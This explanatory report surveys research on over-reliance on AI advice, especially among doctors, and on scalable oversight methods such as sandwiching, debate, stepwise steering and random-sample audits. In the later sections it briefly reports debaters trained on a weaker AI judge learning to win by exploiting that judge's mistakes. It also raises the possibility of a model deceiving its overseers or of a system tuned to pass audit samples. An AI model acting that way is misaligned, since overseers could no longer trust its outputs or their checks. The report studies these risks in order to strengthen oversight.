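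This belief may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people treat advice from any apparent expert.

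### When following the machine is reasonable

A person can follow wrong advice without being biased, because they may have no evidence against it. Even a person with some evidence against the advice may do best to ignore that evidence.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right on 90 out of 100. A doctor feels doubtful about three of the ten wrong verdicts and nine of the 90 right ones. The doubts are informative, since a wrong verdict is three times as likely to cause one. But a doctor who reversed every doubtful verdict would correct three and spoil nine, leaving 84 right answers instead of 90. If p is the share of verdicts that are wrong, s the share of wrong verdicts that cause doubt and f the share of right verdicts that do, reversing the doubtful ones improves accuracy only when

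s / f > (1 − p) / p

A doctor's doubt is a good reason to overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time only if the doctor is more than nine times as likely to doubt a wrong verdict as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely to do so. A doctor whose skill stays the same therefore has less reason to overrule a system as it improves.

This changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If letting a wrong verdict through does ten times as much harm as reversing a right one, the doctor should divide the right-hand side by ten, which lowers the required ratio to 0.9. The ratio of three is well above that, so acting on every doubt is the better policy. A doctor who holds back a doubtful discharge sheet may be making more mistakes overall to avoid the dangerous ones.

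Judging by the success rates in the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion from the supposed AI, because 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct. So the group that seems most biased would have done better by following the suggestions more. Very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as the suggestions.

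Philosophers have argued over whether people should defer completely in such cases. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that if a system is reliably better than you at a type of question, you should replace your own reasons with its output instead of weighing the two together. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than you, any compromise between its answer and yours seems to lower the chance of being right.

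Lange objects that even a better judge may lack information the user has. Users may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI often gives no such sign. Lange recommends treating the AI's output as one strong reason among others. On this view, people should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not consider.

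The disagreement matters to a doctor who can recognise one of those four situations, such as an instruction unlike any the hospital used to test its translation software. Someone who can't recognise any of them will defer to the machine whichever view they hold.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Many AI systems now show the sources for their answers, which should let users check the answers themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use these sources. The 46 doctors came from 21 countries, all treated skin conditions, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

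The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook for passages and uses a language model to answer from them. The doctors judged whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer, and could then keep or change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

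Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with two rates:

- Relative AI reliance covers the decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

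A doctor who always deferred would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a doctor who never changed an answer would score the reverse. A doctor with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. The doctors averaged 64.3% and 64.6%, but their scores differed greatly between answers with and without a citation that seemed to support them.

| | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
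|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Doctors resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support it, but only 35% when one did. These figures come from 25 and 23 decisions, so they are imprecise, but their 95% confidence intervals (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%) are far apart.

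Much of the resistance behind the 92% was a general reluctance to switch, since doctors without a supportive citation also rejected right answers in 33 of 50 cases. A citation that appeared to support the answer made them much more willing to change their minds, but no better at judging when they should. With one, they switched in 77% of the cases where switching helped and 65% of those where it hurt.

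Relying on CORA and its citations was still sensible. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw at least one supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Following CORA on every question would have given the right answer in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), which is better than the doctors did. Someone who gave up a right answer because of a misleading citation may therefore have been following a rule that usually works.

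The doctors were probably misled by passages that were about the right disease and the right drug but didn't establish the answer. The sources' reputations can't explain the mistake, because the researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and textbooks. But the doctors rated the citations after seeing the answer, and some may have judged a passage generously because they already found the answer convincing. To separate these two explanations, Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them. Their study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the overall gain may have come from a second try.

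### Answering first

If people stop thinking once they see an answer, one remedy is to make them think beforehand. Researchers call a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as writing down an answer before seeing the AI's, a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. They relied on bad advice less than people who only received explanations, but tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

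Results elsewhere are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that three such methods failed with 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. The dermatology doctors all answered first but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

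Writing an answer down can also make people too attached to it. Research cited in the radiology trial discussed below found that early suggestions improved diagnosis, while suggestions made after doctors had formed a hypothesis hardly helped. However, GPT-4's overall benefit to US doctors was similar in either order. Answering first preserves an opinion that the AI has not influenced, but it does not show whether that opinion or the AI's is right.

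The doctor with the Chinese sheet can't write their own translation first. Before reading a backtranslation, they could list the doses, durations and warnings it must contain. This might stop a fluent English text from distracting them, but the list is useful only because they can check the backtranslation against it.

### Evidence and explanations

Fact-checkers did better when they saw the quotations an AI had found but not its verdict or reasoning. One reason may be that explanations discourage people from reading the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 83% of people opened all the evidence documents when the AI gave only its verdict and level of certainty. When it also explained its verdict or its level of certainty, 55% to 57% did.

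A passage that only matches the topic can mislead a reader even without a verdict, so hiding the verdict would not have removed the problem in the dermatology study. People supervising an AI can also favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should flag weak search results and show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Even a label that was always right would help only readers who could then examine the passage, because others would have to trust the label as they would a verdict.

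*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easier to check than to find, but an explanation of a Chinese sentence doesn't give an English-speaking doctor an easier way to check its meaning.

Explanations that people cannot easily check may simply persuade them. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had an important piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% after seeing brief reasoning, and 81.7% after seeing long reasoning.

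The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The table gives gains in percentage points over radiologists without AI, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists also gave, as a range where the researchers reported two figures.

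| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's mistakes, which these results support only in comparison with the list. The larger difference between reasoning and a diagnosis alone was in how often radiologists accepted correct diagnoses, at 91% to 94% with reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. Those who saw the reasoning also had a more accurate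 AI, because asking GPT-4 to reason improved its answers.

The researchers tried to remove that second advantage in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, and reasoning still did better. They also compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Reasoning had no significant advantage there, but this comparison left out many of the cases in which AI made the most difference. The figure of 30% also comes from only four cases, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without any AI.

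GPT-4's list of five diagnoses contained the right one in 80% of cases, but radiologists needed an independent way to identify it, and most followed the first choice even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor is less likely to think of a sixth option. Giving people three candidate answers to choose from also made them worse at correcting an AI in tests that resembled AI supervision.

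### Training and warnings

In the trial in Pakistan, doctors were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the results can't show whether it helped. A course can teach doctors that language models make plausible errors, but recognising an error in a particular case still takes medical knowledge.

Practice with the system itself might teach users more, if the examples include its mistakes. The ten flawless examples in the mammography experiment led radiologists to believe the system was better than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. This may be the most useful training for people who cannot check individual answers, because it tells them which languages or types of text they should not use the system for.

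Warnings often fail to stop people from accepting wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The people who knew their AI lacked an important fact still agreed with it more once they saw its reasoning.

A general warning would have a limited effect even on people who took it seriously. It might lead a doctor to reject more translations, but it wouldn't help the doctor decide which ones to reject. A specific warning, such as "the dose in line four may have changed", is more useful because it directs the doctor to a numeral that they can read.

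Dratsch has also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, which could encourage a radiologist to look at the image again. A doctor who can't read Chinese can't check a Chinese translation by rereading it, so greater accountability could lead them only to approve fewer sheets. A warning would help that doctor more if it automatically sent the sentence to a translator.

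## What have experiments with non-experts supervising a more capable AI shown?

Researchers testing whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do need someone who can tell afterwards whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise the AI, and experts who know more than it does grade the result, so the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups.

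One of Cotra's examples resembles the doctor's problem. People fluent in English and French first train the best translation model they can. People who know only one of the languages then try to get equally good translations from the model using their own method. If bilingual graders judge the translations to be as good, the method might be worth trying where nobody is bilingual.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the three roles as follows:

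- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the necessary skill or knowledge. They may question or retrain the model as they like, but may not use help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
- The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably apply it to the task.
- The experts take no part until the end, when they compare the result with what they could have got from the model themselves.

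The non-experts work until they are convinced that the model is doing well, and the experts grade it only after that. If the non-experts were mistaken, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it on tasks where there are no experts to ask.

### Talking to the model

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried the simplest method, letting people talk to the model. Their chat assistant was far weaker than today's. They also simplified Cotra's design: participants could not retrain the model, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced expert graders.

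The first set of questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The second came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Every question in both sets had four possible answers.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others without it. They could ask the model anything and could clear the conversation. Some asked for separate facts before mentioning the question. Others presented each possible answer as a true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

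| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result with written reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both sets, a complementarity that many later experiments did not find. The pairs still scored well below the experts, although the 90% figure is only an estimate by MMLU's creators of what a committee of experts would score.

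The scores leave out one participant from each group because these two did not fit the role of non-expert: without help, they had scored 84% and 89%, better than the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real use. This seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

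Participants were overconfident when they used the model. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, but their accuracy with it was only 75.4%. When the researchers combined the four participants' votes, 84 of the 100 exam questions reached the maximum confidence of 99%. About 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, when only about one should have been at that level of confidence. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to notice the errors.

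### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The gain on exam questions may have involved little checking of the model's work. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts of those conversations. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best on questions for which they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

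Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts do not prove this, since people probably also ask more about questions that are hard for both them and the model. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed the rest, getting a quarter of those right. They would score 57%, as they did. If they had instead accepted the model's answer whenever they did not know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would have scored

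0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which matches the 75.4% they achieved with the model. The calculation is generous to the strategy, because it assumes that the model did as well on the questions people didn't know as on the rest.

For the stories, the same calculation gives about 72%, less than the observed 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in the story experiment. People who had not read a story rarely knew the answer, so they had to get it from the model. They could also check a quotation against the text. This experiment is therefore better evidence that non-experts can supervise a model, at least when they have a source they can read.

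Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest is a sensible way to pass an exam, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Once the model can answer every question the person can, the two together score the same as the model alone. A doctor who knows no Chinese and follows this strategy would accept every translation the model produces.

### Asking a model about questions nobody in the room can answer

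Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants guessed first and were right 55% of the time, just above chance. They then questioned GPT-3.5, using tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, and answered again. (The longer version of the paper mentions GPT-4 when introducing this experiment, but its methods section and appendix, and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, all have GPT-3.5.)

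The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. People who had talked to the model answered 71% correctly, significantly below the model's 75%.

When the model's direct answer was wrong, which happened 192 times, participants still reached the right answer 72 times (38%). But their overall score implies that they also failed to give the right answer about 100 of the 576 times the model had it. They were therefore about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Because the model was right three times out of four, that ratio had to exceed three for them to score higher than the model alone.

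The transcripts show that in 20 of the 72 corrections, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Another 12 came from slips, outside knowledge, a forbidden source or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. So non-experts can sometimes catch a model's mistakes just by questioning it, and here they did so for about one in five. This would not work on a model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other or one that was competently deceiving them.

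Half of the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The effect is plausible because someone who has read a case for the other answer has at least one specific reason to doubt the model's.

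### Research that confirmed the wrong answer

These participants spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. The second experiment removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each, in the same four fields, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. The model's accuracy was 75%, and the freelancers knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

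Half of them also received six guiding questions from GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This group was right on 73% of questions and the other group on 74%, so the guidance did not help. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. Two of those ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores.

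Doing their own research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. This is the confirmation bias that the paper's title refers to, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after a search finds nothing against it. Suppose searching exposes 20 out of every 100 wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If 75% of all answers are right, an answer that survives the search has a 79% chance of being right. But people should lose all confidence in the exposed answers, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment, their average confidence in wrong answers rose. People moved further towards the model's right answers than its wrong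 ones, so their judgement was of some use, but they treated the absence of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

Better guidance might have helped. An expert reviewed GPT-4's six suggestions for each question it got wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model cannot easily direct someone to a mistake that it cannot locate itself. Research still raised confidence in wrong answers among the last 39 participants, even though they could earn an extra $15 for each right answer to 45 of the questions.

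### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a more structured method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them without help. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the debater with the true answer tends to win even when the judge could not have found that answer alone.

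Suppose two systems disagree about whether the Chinese discharge sheet is accurate. The doctor cannot judge the whole sheet, but one system might argue that the word used for "bridge" means a structure over a river, which the doctor could check in a dictionary. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative version of this idea, which aims to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check, without relying on either side to persuade the judge.

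Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. But a model in ordinary use normally argues for the answer it considers best, and is usually right much more than half the time. A method that beats consultancy may therefore do no better than simply believing the model.

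In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer the QuALITY questions, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A participant picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The study split 507 participants across five versions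 of the experiment.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, so the low starting figures do not measure what the public knows. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be a recovery from a starting score that was low by chance. Its final score was less than eight points above random guessing.

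Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing once they had read the debate. Individual judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

The study also included AI judges. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%, so a person who asked either model would probably have done much better than one who judged a debate. But debate is meant to help when nobody can rely on a model to answer honestly. Carro and colleagues gave one debater a false statement to defend, and people still moved towards the truth on average.

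AI judges would be cheaper than people, but their results were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The debates may have given the models little new information, since many of the facts were probably in their training data. Human judges had more to gain, though only on fairly simple factual statements, which the researchers wrote themselves and did not ask specialists to verify.

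Most work on debate has been about training AI, with the judges' verdicts used as rewards, so small improvements in judgement could still be valuable if they were consistent. However, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Steering a model through small decisions

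Debate examines an answer after a model has produced it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to prevent mistakes by helping people explain what they want beforehand. In their example, a person who knows little about software and wants an AI to build a website might write "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and leave out dozens of decisions that a professional would specify.

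The system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as the main functions or the visual design. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also say they don't care or don't know. It records the user's preferences, adjusts the remaining topics to fit them, and then writes a detailed requirements document for the software. Zhou and colleagues scored each document by the share of the intended requirements it satisfied, and compared the method with ordinary conversation and with coding tools that asked the user nothing.

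| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Stepwise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's main claim is a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation (from 35.9% to 55.4%). Compared with asking nothing, the gain was only nine percentage points for Gemini and two for Claude. Gemini's gain is smaller on this comparison because ordinary conversation made its documents worse than asking nothing.

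These scores came entirely from AI models. One played the non-expert, with the intended requirements in its instructions, and another graded the documents. The test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten projects. The documents came closer to the requirements as the person answered more questions, but a test of one person, working from requirements the researchers supplied, cannot show how well the method works for people in general.

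The approach suits tasks in which the person knows what they want but has difficulty expressing it. Before translating "clonazepam bridge", a similar system could ask the doctor what "bridge" means and how many days it should last, though the doctor would still need another way to check the Chinese. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system could build on an early misunderstanding, and say that they do not intend it for safety-critical work.

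### From graded tasks to ungraded ones

Every one of these experiments had an answer key or a grader. Cotra's design requires one, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a method worked or only made people feel confident. In real use there is no key, so a good score in an experiment is a reason to trust the method but doesn't show which of its answers in real use are wrong.

One could reply that people validate any test this way. Researchers developing a blood test for cancer try it on patients whose biopsies have already shown whether they have the disease, and doctors then use it on patients who have not had a biopsy. If the test has a good record, a positive result makes it more likely that the individual patient has cancer. Similarly, if a method is right 78% of the time and nothing else is known about a particular answer, that answer has a 78% chance of being right.

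The reply is correct if the new cases resemble the graded ones. For the blood test they usually do, since patients with and without biopsies can have the same disease, and later biopsies can reveal a problem. The same could be true of the doctor's Chinese sheet, because a hospital can have bilingual reviewers grade sheets like the ones it sends out.

The comparison fails for AI systems that know more than any expert, because experiments can only grade tasks that experts can settle, and the research aims to supervise AI on tasks that they can't. Suppose a method is right 90% of the time on tasks experts can settle and 60% of the time on tasks they can't. Sandwiching experiments would show 90%, and no grader could discover the drop. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests using oversight methods to check whether a model trained on easily graded tasks behaves equally well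 on research tasks that people find hard to judge, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the methods work on such tasks.

The inference also fails if the method worked for a reason that no longer holds, such as that the model lacked facts people knew or tended to contradict itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate did best of the methods they tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A success rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for a stronger one.

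Training can also teach a model to exploit the person or system judging it, whereas a tumour does not change in response to a blood test's past results. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In that situation, the judge's approval becomes weaker evidence as training continues, and a validation done before training would not reveal this.

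Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether an oversight method still beats simply deferring to the AI as questions get harder and models become more capable. If the method's advantage held steady over a wide range of both, we would have some reason to expect it to continue a little beyond what experts can grade. None of the experiments with human supervisors described here varied both question difficulty and model capability.

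## What other checks can justify accepting an output nobody fully understands?

When a human and an AI cannot verify an output together, outside checks can sometimes help. Later events may reveal errors, as interval cancers did in the Swedish screening trial, or a qualified translator may read every sheet. But often nobody learns the outcome, and no translator is available. A hospital could still have experts grade a random sample, or question several specialists who each know part of the subject. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof.

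### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a hospital draws 300 translated instructions at random from last year's discharge sheets, and bilingual doctors find nothing wrong with any of them. The error rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare mistakes. If p is the share of all the instructions that are wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen instructions are all correct is

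(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that fits a clean sample with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 instructions contains no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would be free of errors less than one time in twenty. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Small samples give much weaker limits: the exact formula gives 22% for the twelve ChatGPT-4 translations in which hospital translators saw no potential harm.

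If reviewers also miss some errors and notice only a share d of them, the probability that they find an error in any given instruction is p × d, and the limit on p becomes 3/(n × d). For reviewers who catch half the errors and find none in 300 instructions, the limit is 2% rather than 1%.

An audit like this does not require anyone to understand how the translation system works. If the hospital draws the sample after the system has finished, the system can't have taken special care over the audited instructions. But the 1% limit applies to the whole year's output, and the doctor has to decide about one instruction.

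Suppose one instruction in 500 contains clinical shorthand like "clonazepam bridge", and the system gets all of these wrong and everything else right. The chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%, so the audit would probably find no errors. The conclusion that errors are rare would be correct, since only 0.2% of all instructions are wrong. But every patient whose instruction contains such shorthand would still get a bad translation from their doctor.

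The hospital could avoid this by auditing instructions that contain shorthand separately. Somebody first has to suspect that shorthand is a problem. Doctors can help with this without knowing Chinese, because they know which instructions are unusual and which would be dangerous to get wrong. But each kind of instruction audited separately needs its own sample. Establishing a 1% limit on the error rate for each of ten kinds takes 3,000 error-free translations, 300 per kind, and a hospital may not have 300 examples of the rarest kinds.

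The limit also applies only to the system that produced the sample. A new version may make fewer errors overall and still fail on instructions that the old one translated well. The hospital could run the same 300 English instructions through the new version and ask reviewers to read only the translations that changed. This would save work, provided this year's instructions resemble last year's and the developer has not adjusted the software to do well on those 300.

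### When the auditors disagree

The calculation depends on reviewers being able to recognise an error, but in some fields experts reach opposite verdicts on the same work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, so they first had to establish which proposals were good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers also rated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

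Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. It was 68% in those cases, which made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons.

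Agreement rose further when the researchers kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. The final test has 92 such pairs, many of which compare proposals written for different questions. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The best AI model they tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with those answers 60% of the time.

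Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know about earlier work. More time would help with both. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. That figure matches the study's schedule, which gave researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every fifteen proposals.

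But people can read a proposal carefully and still disagree about it. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would still work in new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

Even if reviewers like these approved 300 outputs in a row, another panel might object to many of them. The 3/n rule would then bound only how often the first panel objects, which may be far from the true error rate. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the researchers say they handled disagreement by looking for cases on which people agree. That is a reasonable way to build a test for AI models, but an auditor who did the same would no longer have a random sample. The disputed cases would be missing, and a system could do badly on those even if it did well on the clear ones.

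### Experts who can only rule things out

An individual expert may also know too little to say what the right answer is. Suppose a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, the lungs, the gut or the nerves. A cardiologist may be certain that the heart is fine without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such negative answers.

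Each question has K possible answers, with one specialist for each. The researchers choose a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer; otherwise, they rule out that option and check whether the AI had chosen it.

Let A be the AI's accuracy and m the share of its answers that match the ruled-out option. When the AI is right there is never a match, because the specialist has ruled out a wrong option. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

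m = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and, rearranging,

A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

If there are four options and 5% of answers match the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1) × q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option. Here that gives 3 × 0.95 − 2, which is also 0.85. Counting the 95% of answers that no specialist contradicted as correct would miss two of every three errors.

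The formula assumes the specialist is chosen at random. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and always picks the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. If a hospital always consulted the specialist in that wrong answer, the match rate would be 15% and the estimated accuracy would be 55%. If the hospital always consulted someone whose field was obviously irrelevant, there would be no matches and the estimate would be 100%.

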